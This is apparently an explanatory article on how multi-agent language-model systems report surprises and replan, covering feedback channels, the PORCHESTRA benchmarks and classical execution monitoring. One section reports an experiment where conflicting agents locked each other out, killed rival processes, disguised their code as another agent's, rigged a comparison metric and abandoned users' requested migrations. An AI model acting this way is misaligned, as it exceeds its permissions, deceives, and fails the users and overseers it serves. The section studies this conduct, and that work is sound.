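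The ORCH system puts the agents under one or more layers of managers. At every time step, each worker reports its progress and anything urgent to its manager. The managers combine these reports, decide whether to revise the plan, and send down new assignments. The researchers tried three designs for the hierarchy and ran each one 1,000 times, across 25 missions and eight language models. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the messages from each failed run and choose its main cause from a list of five, which included insufficient replanning or adaptation.

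| Designer of the hierarchy | Successful runs | Failed through insufficient replanning | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 53.1% | 13.6% | 29% |
| Language model with a critic | 42.2% | 17.6% | 30% |
| Language model alone | 35.2% | 18.8% | 29% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the failure figures are percentages of all runs. This assumption fits because the failure figures and success rates add up to less than 100%, leaving room for the remaining causes of failure.

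Ji and colleagues conclude that better hierarchies make adaptation more reliable. Fewer runs failed through insufficient replanning when a person had designed the hierarchy. But insufficient replanning accounted for the same share of failures under all three designs, so a poor hierarchy doesn't seem to harm replanning in particular. It harmed task assignment much more. Poor task assignment was the main cause of failure in 8.4% of runs when a person designed the hierarchy and 29.6% when the language model designed it alone.

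Missing feedback is unlikely to explain most of the replanning failures, because the workers could report at every step. Labellers also blamed poor coordination or communication in only 0.7% of runs. This fits the earlier evidence from debates, although here too a labeller could have missed a fact that a worker left out.

The researchers acknowledge that independent raters may need to check the labels. Giving each run a single cause also hides how causes combine. If a manager sends firefighters to where the fire was an hour ago and they fail to put it out, the label could be insufficient replanning, a wrong assignment or poor execution. Execution was the most common label for the four rival systems, at 51% to 65%, and some of those failures may have begun with an outdated plan.

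### Three agents with conflicting instructions

The tests above measure whether agents succeed when their plans go wrong. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows what agents do to each other when no one has told them about a conflict. Each run lasted four hours and used three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to translate the same Python backend (the part of a program that runs on a server), but one had instructions to use Rust, another TypeScript and the third Go. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

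Each agent's plan depended on nobody else rewriting the backend. The agents soon had evidence that someone was, because their work kept disappearing or breaking. But all the models quickly concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's script would leave it alone.

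Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The fourth kind was runs that never settled.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens of runs with each model were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and made peace, so the high rate of truces doesn't mean that Mythos 5 behaved well throughout.

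The experiment shows that agents can notice a problem and still act on a stale plan. When the agents saw that something was wrong, they changed their tactics but kept the goal and explained the interference as sabotage. This is local correction again, with worse results than a script that patches a report. In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents worked out that the others had different instructions, removed their own malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. That was the useful response, because only the people who had given the instructions could decide which language the backend should use.

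But false beliefs may not be the main reason for the fighting. An agent that knew everything would still have had instructions that conflicted with the other agents', and might have fought out of loyalty to those instructions. Anthropic presents the experiment as a study of incompatible goals. It suspects that the models that escalated most failed to consider how the others would see the situation, and that the independence that makes agents useful also makes them slow to stop and defer to a person. If these were the main causes, telling every agent about the others at the start might not have prevented the conflict. Repeating the experiment with that change would help separate the two explanations.

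The setup may also have made the conflict worse. At least some agents had administrator rights, so they could lock the others out. All three were copies of one model, and Anthropic found in other experiments that copies tend to make the same choices in the same situation, so if one agent became aggressive, the others were likely to do the same. Agents with fewer permissions, or from different developers, might have behaved differently. Anthropic says something it saw in real use inspired the experiment, but it doesn't describe the case, so the results don't show how often such conflicts happen outside the laboratory.

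Even when runs ended peacefully, the agents sometimes abandoned their original instructions. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which version of the backend performed best. In one, the Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favor Rust. The TypeScript and Go agents accepted defeat and gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

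## How a feedback channel is built

If nobody tells an executor when to report a surprise, it has to decide for itself. In the early 1990s, theorists of teamwork tried to answer that question by working out what team members owe each other. The result, joint intention theory, starts from the example of two people driving home.

### The duty to report

In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) imagine two drivers, A and B, in a convoy. B doesn't know the way home, so A leads until B recognizes the road. Suppose each driver intends to do his part only as long as the other does. If A realizes he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal of leading B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Because A could do this, B may see him make an odd turn, wrongly conclude that he has given up, and make other plans.

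A person who finds out that his own goal is impossible can simply drop it. In a team, one member may know that the goal is impossible while the others keep working. Levesque and colleagues therefore define a joint commitment so that it survives a private discovery. While A and B are committed to a goal, each can count on the other to be in one of three states, shown here for A:

- A doesn't believe that they have reached the goal, and still wants to reach it.
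- A believes that they have reached it, and wants both of them to know this.
- A believes that they can never reach it, and wants both of them to know this.

These obligations end only when the two members have a mutual belief about the outcome, meaning that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. Levesque and colleagues prove that a member who privately learns that the goal is impossible then has a new lasting goal of making this mutually known. So the duty to report follows from the commitment and needs no separate rule.

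Such a commitment takes extra effort. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) argued that agents accept this because it lets them share work despite certain failures and misunderstandings. The commitment can also depend on a reason, and end when that reason no longer holds. So an MIT OpenCourseWare note on the paper lists irrelevance, along with success and impossibility, as something a team has to communicate. The cancelled order is a case of irrelevance, since it could still be shipped but there was no longer any reason to ship it.

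The database move fits the theory less well. The nightly report made step 4 harmful, but the team could still achieve its goal of moving the customer records. An executor that only had to report news about the final goal could therefore have kept quiet without breaking its commitment. One way around this is to treat the plan itself as the joint goal, so that the team commits to carrying out all four steps without breaking anything. The executor on step 2 would then have had something to report, but it could have recognized this only if it had seen the other three steps.

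Levesque and colleagues also assume that team members can always reach mutual belief eventually, which isn't true if the orchestrator has stopped checking for messages. But a team may not need full mutual belief. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) shows by example that agents can act jointly without it, and proposes a variant called action-stamped common belief. In practice, a planner only needs to receive an executor's finding before the step that the finding would change.

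### When a report is worth sending

Joint intention theory was meant as groundwork. Tambe turned it into a program called STEAM, described in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), after his team had trouble with simulated helicopter pilots for military training. The team had first written coordination rules by hand for each situation, but in demonstrations in 1995 and 1996 the pilots kept failing in ways nobody had foreseen. In one run, a pilot unexpectedly destroyed an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to evade and told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its message.

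The detour came from a stale plan, because only one pilot knew the threat had gone. Adding a rule for each failure didn't help much, since new failures kept appearing as the missions grew. STEAM replaced these rules with about 300 general ones based on joint intentions. Its agents represent the team's goals and plans explicitly and use them to work out what they must tell each other.

In one practical departure from the theory, Tambe had STEAM's agents weigh the resources a message uses and the risks it carries against the harm of leaving the team uncoordinated. As a simplified illustration, let *p* be the chance that the planner needs a fact it doesn't have, *L* the loss if it acts without that fact, and *c* the loss from sending the message. Reporting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

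For language-model agents, *c* can be very small. In the system that Feng and colleagues built, all the messages between sub-agents and the orchestrator cost about one US cent for an average Gaia2 task, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a $10 loss is roughly enough to justify them. But the token price doesn't account for interruptions, and too many updates had distracted Anthropic's early research agents. Estimating *p* and *L* is harder, because an executor with access only to its own step has little information about the planner's potential loss.

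A duty to report isn't sufficient, because an agent that crashes, as the scout did, can no longer send its news. The agents waiting for the scout's report also needed a rule for what to do if they heard nothing, such as checking after a set time.

### Four routes to the planner

Once an executor has decided to report, the route affects who else must recognize that the finding matters.

| Route | Who must recognize that it matters | When it arrives | How it fails |
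|---|---|---|---|
| Return value at the end | The executor when it writes its result, then the planner | When the executor finishes, or when the slowest of a group does | The result omits the finding, or arrives too late |
| Message during the task | The executor while it works, then the planner | At the planner's next turn | The executor doesn't send it, or sends so many that the planner overlooks it |
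| Message bus | The executor, and whoever chose the topics that each agent receives | At the receiving agent's next turn | No agent receives that topic, or the router misfiles the message |
| Shared store | Mainly the agent that reads the entry | When another agent next looks | Nobody looks, or agents keep reacting to each other's entries |

A return value is the simplest channel and would have been fast enough for the database move. The executor on step 2 finished well before another executor deleted the table, so one more sentence in its result would have reached the planner in time. A message during the task helps when the executor could finish too late to prevent harm, or would waste a lot of work before finishing. Developers can already choose between such arrangements in Claude Code. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes sub-agents, which work within one session, from separate sessions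 that message each other and from teams of sessions that Claude supervises.

On a message bus, agents publish messages under topics, and a router delivers each message to the agents that subscribe to its topic. An executor can publish a finding without knowing which agents need it. In Anthropic's example, one agent sorts security alerts and others investigate particular kinds. The design suits work that arrives as events, and a developer can add an agent without changing how the others are connected.

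Publish-subscribe suits unforeseen discoveries less well, because somebody has to choose the topics in advance. In the valve purchase, the Birch sub-agent could have published the takeover under "changes of ownership", but an orchestrator that took the suppliers' independence for granted would have had no reason to subscribe. A misfiled message is also hard to notice. Anthropic warns that if the router drops an event, the system does nothing instead of crashing. Using a language model as the router allows looser matching but introduces its own errors.

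A shared store is a database, file or document that all the agents can read and write. The agents that read a finding, rather than the agent that recorded it, then do much of the work of recognizing why it matters. The Birch sub-agent would only have to record that Alder owns Birch, and the sub-agent researching Alder could then see why that matters. In a similar example from Anthropic, one agent reading academic papers comes across a key researcher, and the agent studying the industry can immediately look into that person's company. The store also keeps working if one agent stops, whereas a failed orchestrator or router halts everything.

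But an entry has no effect until an agent reads it and acts on it. The executors that shipped cancelled orders had retrieved the customer's latest requirement but still followed the old plan. A store can also cause loops, in which agents keep responding to each other's entries and the work never converges. Locks and version numbers handle simultaneous writes, but loops need a stopping rule, such as a time limit or a maximum number of rounds without new findings.

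Anthropic suggests a bus when messages should trigger actions and a store when agents build on each other's findings. It says production systems often combine designs. For stale plans, a sensible combination would be to record every finding in a store and also message the planner when a finding contradicts the plan. Anthropic's guide reports no measurements of how often each route loses a finding, so the comparison rests on Anthropic's experience and on how the routes work.

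### Requests with a fixed form

A free-text report leaves the planner to work out what should change. *Adaptive Domain Modeling with Language Models* (Babu, Schillinger and Asfour, 2025) describes TAPAS, a system that makes the reporting agent specify the change. Three language-model agents prepare a problem for a conventional planning program. One defines the properties that objects can have and the actions available, another describes the starting state, and a third writes the goal. A later agent can request a change from an earlier one only by calling one of a few tools. It can report a missing or incorrect property, a missing object, or an action that needs to change, and each tool requires a description.

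Suppose the user wants the blue block on top of the red one, but the model doesn't include color. The goal agent reports the missing property. The agent responsible for the model adds it, and the agent responsible for the starting state asks the user what color each block is. The agent that receives a report can also reject it. In tests, the agent responsible for the model correctly did so when later agents mistakenly reported a property as missing.

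Babu and colleagues tried four kinds of new requirement, with five problems for each. TAPAS succeeded on all the problems about color, 90% of those about size, and 100% and 70% of those about battery levels in two settings. The lowest score came mainly from an agent that assumed a starting battery level when it should have asked the user. A channel for questions doesn't help if an agent fills in missing information itself, as the Birch sub-agent did when it entered Alder's delivery time.

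The nightly report would fit one of these forms, as a missing object, but the cancelled order would fit none of them. A fixed form works only for the kinds of surprise its designer expected. The exchange in TAPAS also happens before the plan runs. During execution, a separate agent checks the outcome and can make a local correction by sending the executor back with new instructions. TAPAS leaves calling the planner again after an execution error to future work.

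### Stopping to ask in PORCHESTRA

Feng and colleagues (October 2026) carry the idea into execution. In their system, PORCHESTRA, a sub-agent can pause at any step and ask the orchestrator to change its harness. The exchange works as follows:

1. The orchestrator creates a sub-agent and gives it a subgoal, context, tools and a step budget, which is 30 steps by default on Gaia2.
2. At each step, the sub-agent either uses a tool or contacts the orchestrator. Its instructions suggest making contact when it can't resolve an obstacle alone, for example because the task is ambiguous or an essential tool is unavailable.
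3. To make contact, it picks one of three actions. "Submit" returns a finished result, "revise" asks for a change, and "stop" abandons an approach that isn't working.
4. Its message contains a status (what it has done and what is blocking it), a request (what it wants changed) and evidence (the tool results that support the request).
5. After a "revise", the sub-agent pauses. The orchestrator can change its harness, end its work, create another sub-agent or finish the whole task.
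6. If the orchestrator changes the harness, the system adds the change to the sub-agent's history, and the same sub-agent continues from where it paused.

The last step saves work because an orchestrator that can respond only by creating a new sub-agent loses the old one's history, except for what the old one put in its result. The evidence signal deals with another weakness of summaries. For web research, the sub-agent is instructed to copy the relevant tool output word for word and add no conclusions of its own, so the orchestrator can judge the finding itself.

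In one example from Gaia2, the user wants to meet a client, Deniz, at a wine bar, and asks the agent to book a cab and message a group if she confirms within three minutes. The sub-agent creates the calendar event and emails her. When two other people write, the sub-agent asks each time whether the message changes anything, and the orchestrator tells it to keep looking for Deniz's answer. When her email arrives, the deadline may have passed, so the sub-agent asks before acting. The orchestrator tells it to check the email. Deniz had confirmed, so the sub-agent books the cab and messages the group.

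In AOrchestra, the orchestrator has to wait for a result. On the same task, one of its sub-agents waited 180 seconds and reported that nobody had confirmed. A second sub-agent searched the mailbox and reported the same, so the cab was never booked.

Another example shows how late a sub-agent can ask for help. It needed the population of Greenland as given on Wikipedia at the start of 2021. It could have used the feedback channel at any time, but it took 26 steps, nearly all of them searches, before requesting access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it 15 more steps, a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's archive. The sub-agent found the number on its next step.

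### How much the wait matters

The benefit of interrupting a task depends on how long the planner would otherwise wait. In the earlier example of stopping a deletion, an orchestrator that could respond only at the end of a run of *H* steps had at most a min(1, δ/*H*) chance of responding in time, where δ is the number of steps available. With *H* = 40 and δ = 5, that chance is at most 12.5%. The assumption is equally likely to fail at any point in the run, so the delay averages *H*/2, or 20 steps.

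A smarter orchestrator can't improve these odds, because it can't act until the run ends. Shorter runs would help, but if the sub-agent needs at least *H* steps to do coherent work, this design can't do any better.

PORCHESTRA replaces that wait with the time a sub-agent takes to notice the problem and decide to ask. The delay is one step if the sub-agent asks on its next step, but the mathematics sets no upper limit. If the sub-agent never notices the problem, the orchestrator waits as long as before.

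The bound also assumes that a discovery is equally likely at every point in a run. The executor on step 2 found the nightly report while checking its finished work, when it was about to return a result anyway. If many discoveries come that late, waiting until the end to report them does less harm than the bound implies.

### What the tests of PORCHESTRA show

Feng and colleagues tested their own system, PORCHESTRA, against seven others on the 128 Gaia2 tasks. The table shows the number of tasks solved, converted from their percentages. Each cell gives PORCHESTRA's score first and the best rival's second.

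| Model running the sub-agents | Adaptability (32 tasks) | Time (32 tasks) | All groups (128 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 vs. 8 | 8 vs. 7 | 61 vs. 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 vs. 9 | 12 vs. 8 | 69 vs. 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 vs. 12 | 9 vs. 9 | 71 vs. 57 |

PORCHESTRA has the highest total with all three models, but several of the margins within groups are only a task or two. Chance could also explain any one of the leads in the totals. By a rough calculation, two equally good systems would differ by at least 9 or 10 tasks out of 128 in about one of every four or five comparisons, and by at least 14 in about one of twelve. Chance is a less likely explanation for all three leads together, since they all favor PORCHESTRA.

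The best rival overall was AOrchestra when the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, and a single ReAct agent with the other two models. The comparison with single agents is slightly uneven because PORCHESTRA always used Gemini 3 Flash as its orchestrator, so with the DeepSeek models it had help from a second model that the single agent lacked. When both systems used only Gemini 3 Flash, PORCHESTRA led by nine tasks, only one of them in Adaptability.

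The instructions for Gaia2 may explain part of the gain. They require a sub-agent to report every new notification to the orchestrator before changing anything else. The rule is sensible, but it means the sub-agent doesn't have to recognize which news matters. It would not have helped the executor in the database move, which would have received no notification about the nightly report.

To see which parts of the message mattered, Feng and colleagues removed the status, request and evidence signals one at a time. Success on Gaia2, averaged over two runs, fell each time, and fell most without the evidence. They also limited what the orchestrator could change. Preventing it from changing the sub-agent's task lowered the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, or about 13 tasks. Preventing changes to the sub-agent's context, tools or step budget lowered it by between 6 and 8 points each. Changing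 the task, which is the closest of these to revising a plan, therefore helped most, though the differences between the other three amount to only a task or two.

Another experiment compared rules for when to call the orchestrator. The researchers took tools away from sub-agents at random and measured how often the system recovered. When sub-agents could ask for help, it recovered in 92% of cases, with a mean delay of 1.67 steps. The alternatives were to call the orchestrator every 5, 10 or 20 steps (polling), or only when a sub-agent finished or hit an error. With more frequent polling, the system recovered faster and more often, but at a higher cost.

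On complete Gaia2 tasks, frequent polling helped with Adaptability but could lower the overall score by interrupting work that was going well. Waiting until the end or until an error occurred missed problems that produced no error. PORCHESTRA did better overall than either approach.

The 92% recovery rate applies to an obstacle that is hard to overlook. A sub-agent that loses a tool finds out the next time it tries to use it, and its instructions mention unavailable tools as a reason to ask. The experiment shows that sub-agents can report such obstacles quickly through the channel. It doesn't measure how often a sub-agent would notice a fact that ruins another agent's task without affecting its own.

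Asking for help didn't make the system more expensive. With Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the executor, an average Gaia2 task cost about 10 US cents in PORCHESTRA, 17 in AOrchestra and 16 in Orchestra-o1, another system that changes course between tasks. Communication made up 9% of PORCHESTRA's cost but saved more than that by reducing work done under the wrong instructions. On the web-research test GAIA, communication made up about 35% of the cost, but PORCHESTRA was still the cheapest of the three.

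The reports are also useful after the task is over. Feng and colleagues used them to train a small orchestrator, Qwen3.5-9B, to delegate better. In one task, the orchestrator had looked up crime rates for 18 postal codes. It then told a sub-agent to check the remaining 12, find the lowest rate among all 30 and save the apartments there, but did not pass on the first 18 rates. The sub-agent found a minimum of 12.17 among its 12. Before saving anything, it asked for the missing rates, which included a lower one of 3.44. The training method turned this exchange into advice to include earlier results when delegating.

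This training raised the small orchestrator's success rate on Gaia2 to 49.2%, from 43.8% for a version that had only learned from examples of a stronger model's decisions. The postal-code case also shows why an executor should know the purpose of its task. Because the instructions mentioned the lowest rate of all, the sub-agent could tell that its own 12 results weren't enough. If the orchestrator had asked only for those 12 rates, the sub-agent would have had no reason to object.

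### The message that step 2 should have sent

In the database move, the executor returned "done". Using PORCHESTRA's three signals, it could have sent this:

- Action: revise.
- Status: Billing now runs on the new table. A nightly report still reads the old table and will miss new billing entries. No workaround is in place.
- Request: Do not delete the old table in step 4 yet. Add a step to switch the nightly report, and search for other programs that read the old table.
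- Evidence: The job schedule lists "nightly_report" at 02:00. Line 12 of its script reads "SELECT id, balance FROM customers_old". Only billing's own files and the job schedule have been checked so far.

The status shows that the step succeeded but the plan has a problem, which "done" had concealed. It also shows that no workaround has been added. If the executor had already added its script to copy entries back, it should report that, because the planner would need to remove the script later. The evidence lets the planner check the claim without repeating the work. It also shows how far the search went, which matters because one unknown program has turned up and there may be others.

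The request format fits this case awkwardly, because "revise" in PORCHESTRA is mainly a way for a sub-agent to ask for changes to its own task and resources. Here the executor needs nothing for itself, and the change concerns someone else's step. The executor can describe the change in the free-text part of the request, but the form doesn't prompt for it, as a field asking "Does this affect any other step?" would.

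An executor that had never seen step 4 couldn't write this request, but it could still send the status and evidence and leave the planner to see the connection. The planner can make such a report more likely by stating its assumption in the original task: "The plan assumes that only billing and the support tool read the old table, so report anything else that does." The executor then only has to compare what it finds with that assumption and doesn't need to understand the whole plan.

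### One agent for both jobs

A feedback channel is unnecessary if the agent that makes the discovery also holds the plan. A single agent working through the database move would have found the nightly report at step 2 and still had it in its context at step 4. It might still have deleted the table, but not because a message was lost.

Anthropic generally argues for starting with a single agent. It has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. In its tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. In one experiment, Anthropic divided software work between a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, and the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

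Its advice is to divide work by the context each part needs, not by the type of work. Planning, implementing and testing a feature draw on the same knowledge, so one agent should do all three. This is an argument against separating planner and executor, at least within a single piece of work.

The results from Feng and colleagues give it some support. On Gaia2, a single ReAct agent beat every orchestrated system except PORCHESTRA with two of the three models. On 100 software repairs from the SWE-Bench Verified test, PORCHESTRA solved 71, 77 and 79 with the three models, while Mini-SWE, a minimal single agent that works through shell commands, solved 70, 75 and 73. Those leads of one, two and six repairs are small, given that PORCHESTRA adds a second agent and a communication protocol.

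A single agent can also lose a finding, because its context fills up over a long task and the discovery from step 2 may be buried under later output or removed. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) describes how every file an agent reads and every tangent it follows stays in its context, which slows its responses and raises the cost. Methods for condensing an agent's history are easing this limit, and Anthropic expects its thresholds for splitting work to shift as models improve.

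According to Anthropic, splitting work among agents is still worthwhile when a subtask involves a lot of reading but needs only a short answer, when several searches can run in parallel, or when a single agent would have too many tools to choose well among them, often 20 or more. Anthropic also recommends a separate agent for checking finished work, since a tester can run a program without knowing how it was written. PORCHESTRA's result on GAIA fits this advice, since with Gemini 3 Flash it solved 78% of the tasks and, like AOrchestra, beat the single agent.

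Claude Code follows a version of this rule. The main agent edits files and runs commands itself, and sends sub-agents to search and investigate. The agent that holds the plan therefore also takes the risky actions, so a lost finding can do harm only if the main agent acts without noticing that it is missing. In the database move, sub-agents would search the company's code for every program that reads the old table, and the main agent would carry out all four steps.

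The valve purchase is harder to classify. The plan wrongly assumed that the four suppliers were independent, so researching each one seemed like a separate task that could go to a parallel sub-agent. A developer who divides work this way is also relying on an assumption in the plan, and the sub-agents need some way to report that it has failed.

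## Detecting that a plan no longer fits

A feedback channel helps only if an executor notices a problem. A system can also check for problems itself by comparing the plan's assumptions with the world while the plan runs. Researchers call this execution monitoring, and it works only for assumptions that somebody has recorded. In the database move, a short program could have searched the company's code for anything else that read the old table. But the plan listed four steps and no assumptions, so nothing triggered that search.

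### Preconditions, effects and causal links

Planning programs from before language models recorded much more than a list of steps. Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, give the standard definition of an action. It has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action can run, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. For the last step of the database move, these could be:

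- Action: delete the old table.
- Preconditions: the new table holds the records, and nothing reads the old table.
- Effect: the old table no longer exists.

These lists are defined for each type of action, so every plan that deletes a table gets the same preconditions. A language model that writes its plan in plain English has no such list unless a developer supplies one.

A causal link records how one step depends on another. *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (Borrajo and Veloso, 2024) defines it as a fact, the action that makes the fact true (the producer) and the action that needs it (the consumer). In the database move, "copy the table" produces the fact "the new table holds the records", and "switch billing" consumes it. If something makes the fact false between the two steps, the consumer will fail or do damage. A fact that was already true before the plan began can also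 have a link, which starts at the beginning of the plan. "Nothing else reads the old table" would have such a link to step 4, and the link could break at any point before then.

With these records, a system can check the next action or the whole remaining plan. Checking only the next action takes less work, but problems surface later. Before step 3, the system would confirm that the new table holds the records, then switch the support tool. It would notice the problem with the nightly report only when it reached the deletion. If it checked the whole remaining plan, it would notice the problem in step 2, when the report came to light. However, it might also flag problems that would have gone away by themselves.

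### Triangle tables, O-Plan2 and SIADEX

*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a way to check the whole remaining plan. The robot, Shakey, moved boxes between rooms, and its actions often went wrong. Its program stored each plan in a triangle table, a staircase-shaped grid showing which facts each step adds and which later steps need them. For any step, the program could read from the table everything that had to be true for the rest of the plan to succeed.

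After each action, the program looked for the latest step whose required facts were all true, and continued from that step. The robot skipped the steps for moving a box if the box was already in the right room, and pushed again if a push had failed. The program called the planner only if it could not continue from any step.

Later planners added other checks. Georgievski and Aiello compared seven hierarchical planners, which break large tasks into smaller ones, and found that only three had advanced monitoring. One of these, O-Plan2, gives its monitor the plan, tables of the plan's causal structure and a monitoring strategy. The strategy can be to report the outcome of every action, watch only certain actions, check when actions start and end, or report only when the whole plan has finished. A system that reports only at the end could delete the old table before reporting a problem.

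SIADEX, a system used to plan forest firefighting, checks each action's preconditions before execution and its effects afterwards. It also checks the timing of actions and the plan's causal links, so it can detect a broken link immediately. Human experts can report problems that the system misses.

The third planner, SIPE-2, starts from a list of facts that differ from what the plan expected and uses rules to infer what else has changed. In the valve purchase, a program with the rule that a company and its owner are not independent suppliers could have inferred from "Alder owns Birch" which assumption had failed.

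### Working backward from the goal

Regression is a way to calculate what the remaining plan needs. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, define it as finding the most general condition that must hold before an action so that a given condition holds afterwards. If conditions are simple lists of facts, the calculation is short. Start with the facts needed after the action, remove those that the action makes true, and add the action's preconditions:

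before = (after − facts the action makes true) + preconditions

This assumes that the action doesn't make any of the needed facts false. To check a whole plan, a program starts with the goal and repeats the calculation for each step, from last to first.

In the database move, the goal is that the old table is gone and the new table holds the records. The last two steps give:

1. Step 4 deletes the old table, so "the old table is gone" drops out of the list. The step's preconditions come in. Before step 4, the new table must hold the records and nothing may read the old table.
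2. Step 3 makes the support tool stop reading the old table. Before step 3, the new table must therefore hold the records, and nothing except the support tool may read the old table.

Going back through step 2 adds an exception for billing. The condition becomes that nothing except billing and the support tool reads the old table, which the planner had assumed but not written down. Regression can recover this assumption automatically if someone has recorded "nothing reads the old table" as a precondition of the deletion.

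The system should have watched that condition. It was false once step 2 was complete, because the nightly report, which wasn't the support tool, still read the old table. A monitor with this information would have stopped the plan before step 3. Checking only step 3 would have revealed no problem, since the support tool can switch tables whether or not the report does.

The check also has to cover more than the planner's own records. Many planners make the closed-world assumption, which means they treat any fact missing from their records as false. If those records list only billing and the support tool as readers of the table, the check will pass even though the nightly report also reads it. To find the report, the system has to search the job schedule or the database's query log.

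Negative conditions like this are also harder to simplify. Little and Muise study planning problems with axioms, which are rules that derive some facts from others. For example, an axiom could derive "something reads the old table" from facts about individual programs. Their most economical method for choosing which facts to watch doesn't work when an action needs a derived fact to be false. The system can show that something reads the table by finding one program that does, but it must rule out every program to show that nothing does.

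### How often a plan survives a change

Little and Muise tested how often a plan could continue after an unexpected change. They simulated plans in eight planning domains and changed one variable at a random step. The monitor then compared the new situation with the regressed condition for every step. If the situation matched one of these conditions, the plan could continue from that step without replanning. They ran 10,000 trials per problem for each version of the method.

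The table shows how often this worked on the smallest and largest problem in each domain. The second column gives the average share of variables that the rest of the plan could ignore.

| Domain | Variables the plan could ignore | Recovered, smallest problem | Recovered, largest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSR (restoring a power supply) | 25% | 71.60% | 18.87% |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 49% | 67.29% | 48.33% |
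| Labyrinth (a maze that shifts) | 31% | 40.75% | 0.19% |
| Optical Telegraphs (a signaling system) | 73% | 40.61% | 40.71% |
| Quantum (fitting a program onto a quantum computer) | 25% | 30.04% | 23.21% |
| Philosophers (avoiding deadlock) | 35% | 24.65% | 21.03% |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 13% | 24.54% | 2.21% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0% | 0.25% | 0.24% |

Part of the spread comes from how much of the world each plan depends on. The first Sokoban problem has only three basic variables, from which rules derive 70 others. The plan needs all three basic variables, so almost any change matters. An elevator plan can ignore about half of its variables at a typical step, so many changes don't affect it.

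This doesn't fully explain the results for Optical Telegraphs, where plans could ignore 73% of the variables but recovered only about 41% of the time. In these trials, the changes fell more often on variables with many possible values, which the plans may have depended on more. Choosing variables this way lowered the recovery rate for Optical Telegraphs by 25% on average. The drop in Labyrinth from 41% to 0.2% is harder to explain.

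Little and Muise conclude that their monitor avoided replanning roughly half the time. The averages in their table are lower, at 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest.

The method finds conditions that are enough for the plan to succeed but may be stricter than necessary. The monitor can therefore trigger replanning when the old plan would have worked, but it won't accept a broken plan as long as its model of the world is correct. A low recovery rate therefore doesn't mean that the monitor overlooked changes. In these tests the model was always correct, because every surprise was a new value for a variable it already contained. The tests didn't cover changes involving something missing from the model, such as a nightly report that nobody had listed.

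### Which assumptions are worth checking

Checking every condition after every step can cost more than it saves. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats each check as something to buy only if the information is worth the price. To work this out, a system needs to know:

- how likely the precondition is to fail
- how bad it would be to attempt the action anyway
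- how good the best alternative plan is at each point
- how accurate the check is, and what it costs.

For a perfectly accurate check just before a step, the expected value is

Pr(failure) × (*v*(repair) − *v*(fail))

where *v*(repair) is the value of the best plan if the system learns of the problem before the step, and *v*(fail) is the value if it finds out by trying the step.

Suppose that in the database move there is a 10% chance that another program reads the old table. Adding a step for that program takes one hour, but restoring the table after a mistaken deletion takes nine. Searching for other readers then saves an average of 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes, before counting the search itself, so a ten-minute search is worthwhile. If the chance were only 0.1%, the average saving would be about 29 seconds.

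The best time to check depends on how quickly the alternatives get worse. In Boutilier's example, a traveler plans to go from A to C through B, and the road from B to C may close. If there is a good detour from B, the traveler can wait until B to check. If the only good detour starts at A, the traveler should check before leaving. An early warning about a traffic jam may be useless, because the jam could clear before the traveler gets there.

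By this reasoning, the database move needs one search shortly before step 4, since adding a step for the report takes about as much work then as it would have earlier. Boutilier suggests concentrating on critical points, after which abandoning the plan becomes much harder. Deleting a table and signing a contract are both examples.

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. It treats monitoring as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for making decisions when the true state of the world is hidden. Solving it for one three-step plan took 2.7 hours. Boutilier's approximation solves a separate small problem for each precondition and combines the answers. It took about six seconds, and its decisions were on average within 5% of the best possible value. When every precondition was at least 90% likely to hold, all its decisions were optimal.

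Judging each precondition separately can understate the risk of continuing with a plan. Ten preconditions that are each 95% likely to hold may each look safe enough, but the chance that all ten hold is only about 60%. Boutilier therefore adjusts the value of continuing to account for later preconditions that might fail.

The model also assumes that preconditions fail independently, but in the valve purchase, one takeover changed Birch's ownership, factory and delivery times at once. The system also needs the failure probabilities in advance. A company that moves databases every week could estimate how often it finds a forgotten reader, but an agent doing a task for the first time would have to guess. For such an agent, the useful part of the model may be the rough advice to check before steps where a mistake would be serious.

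### When a better plan has appeared

A change can also make a better plan possible while the old one still works. If another team has already switched the support tool to the new table, step 3 is unnecessary. A monitor that checks only for broken preconditions would miss this.

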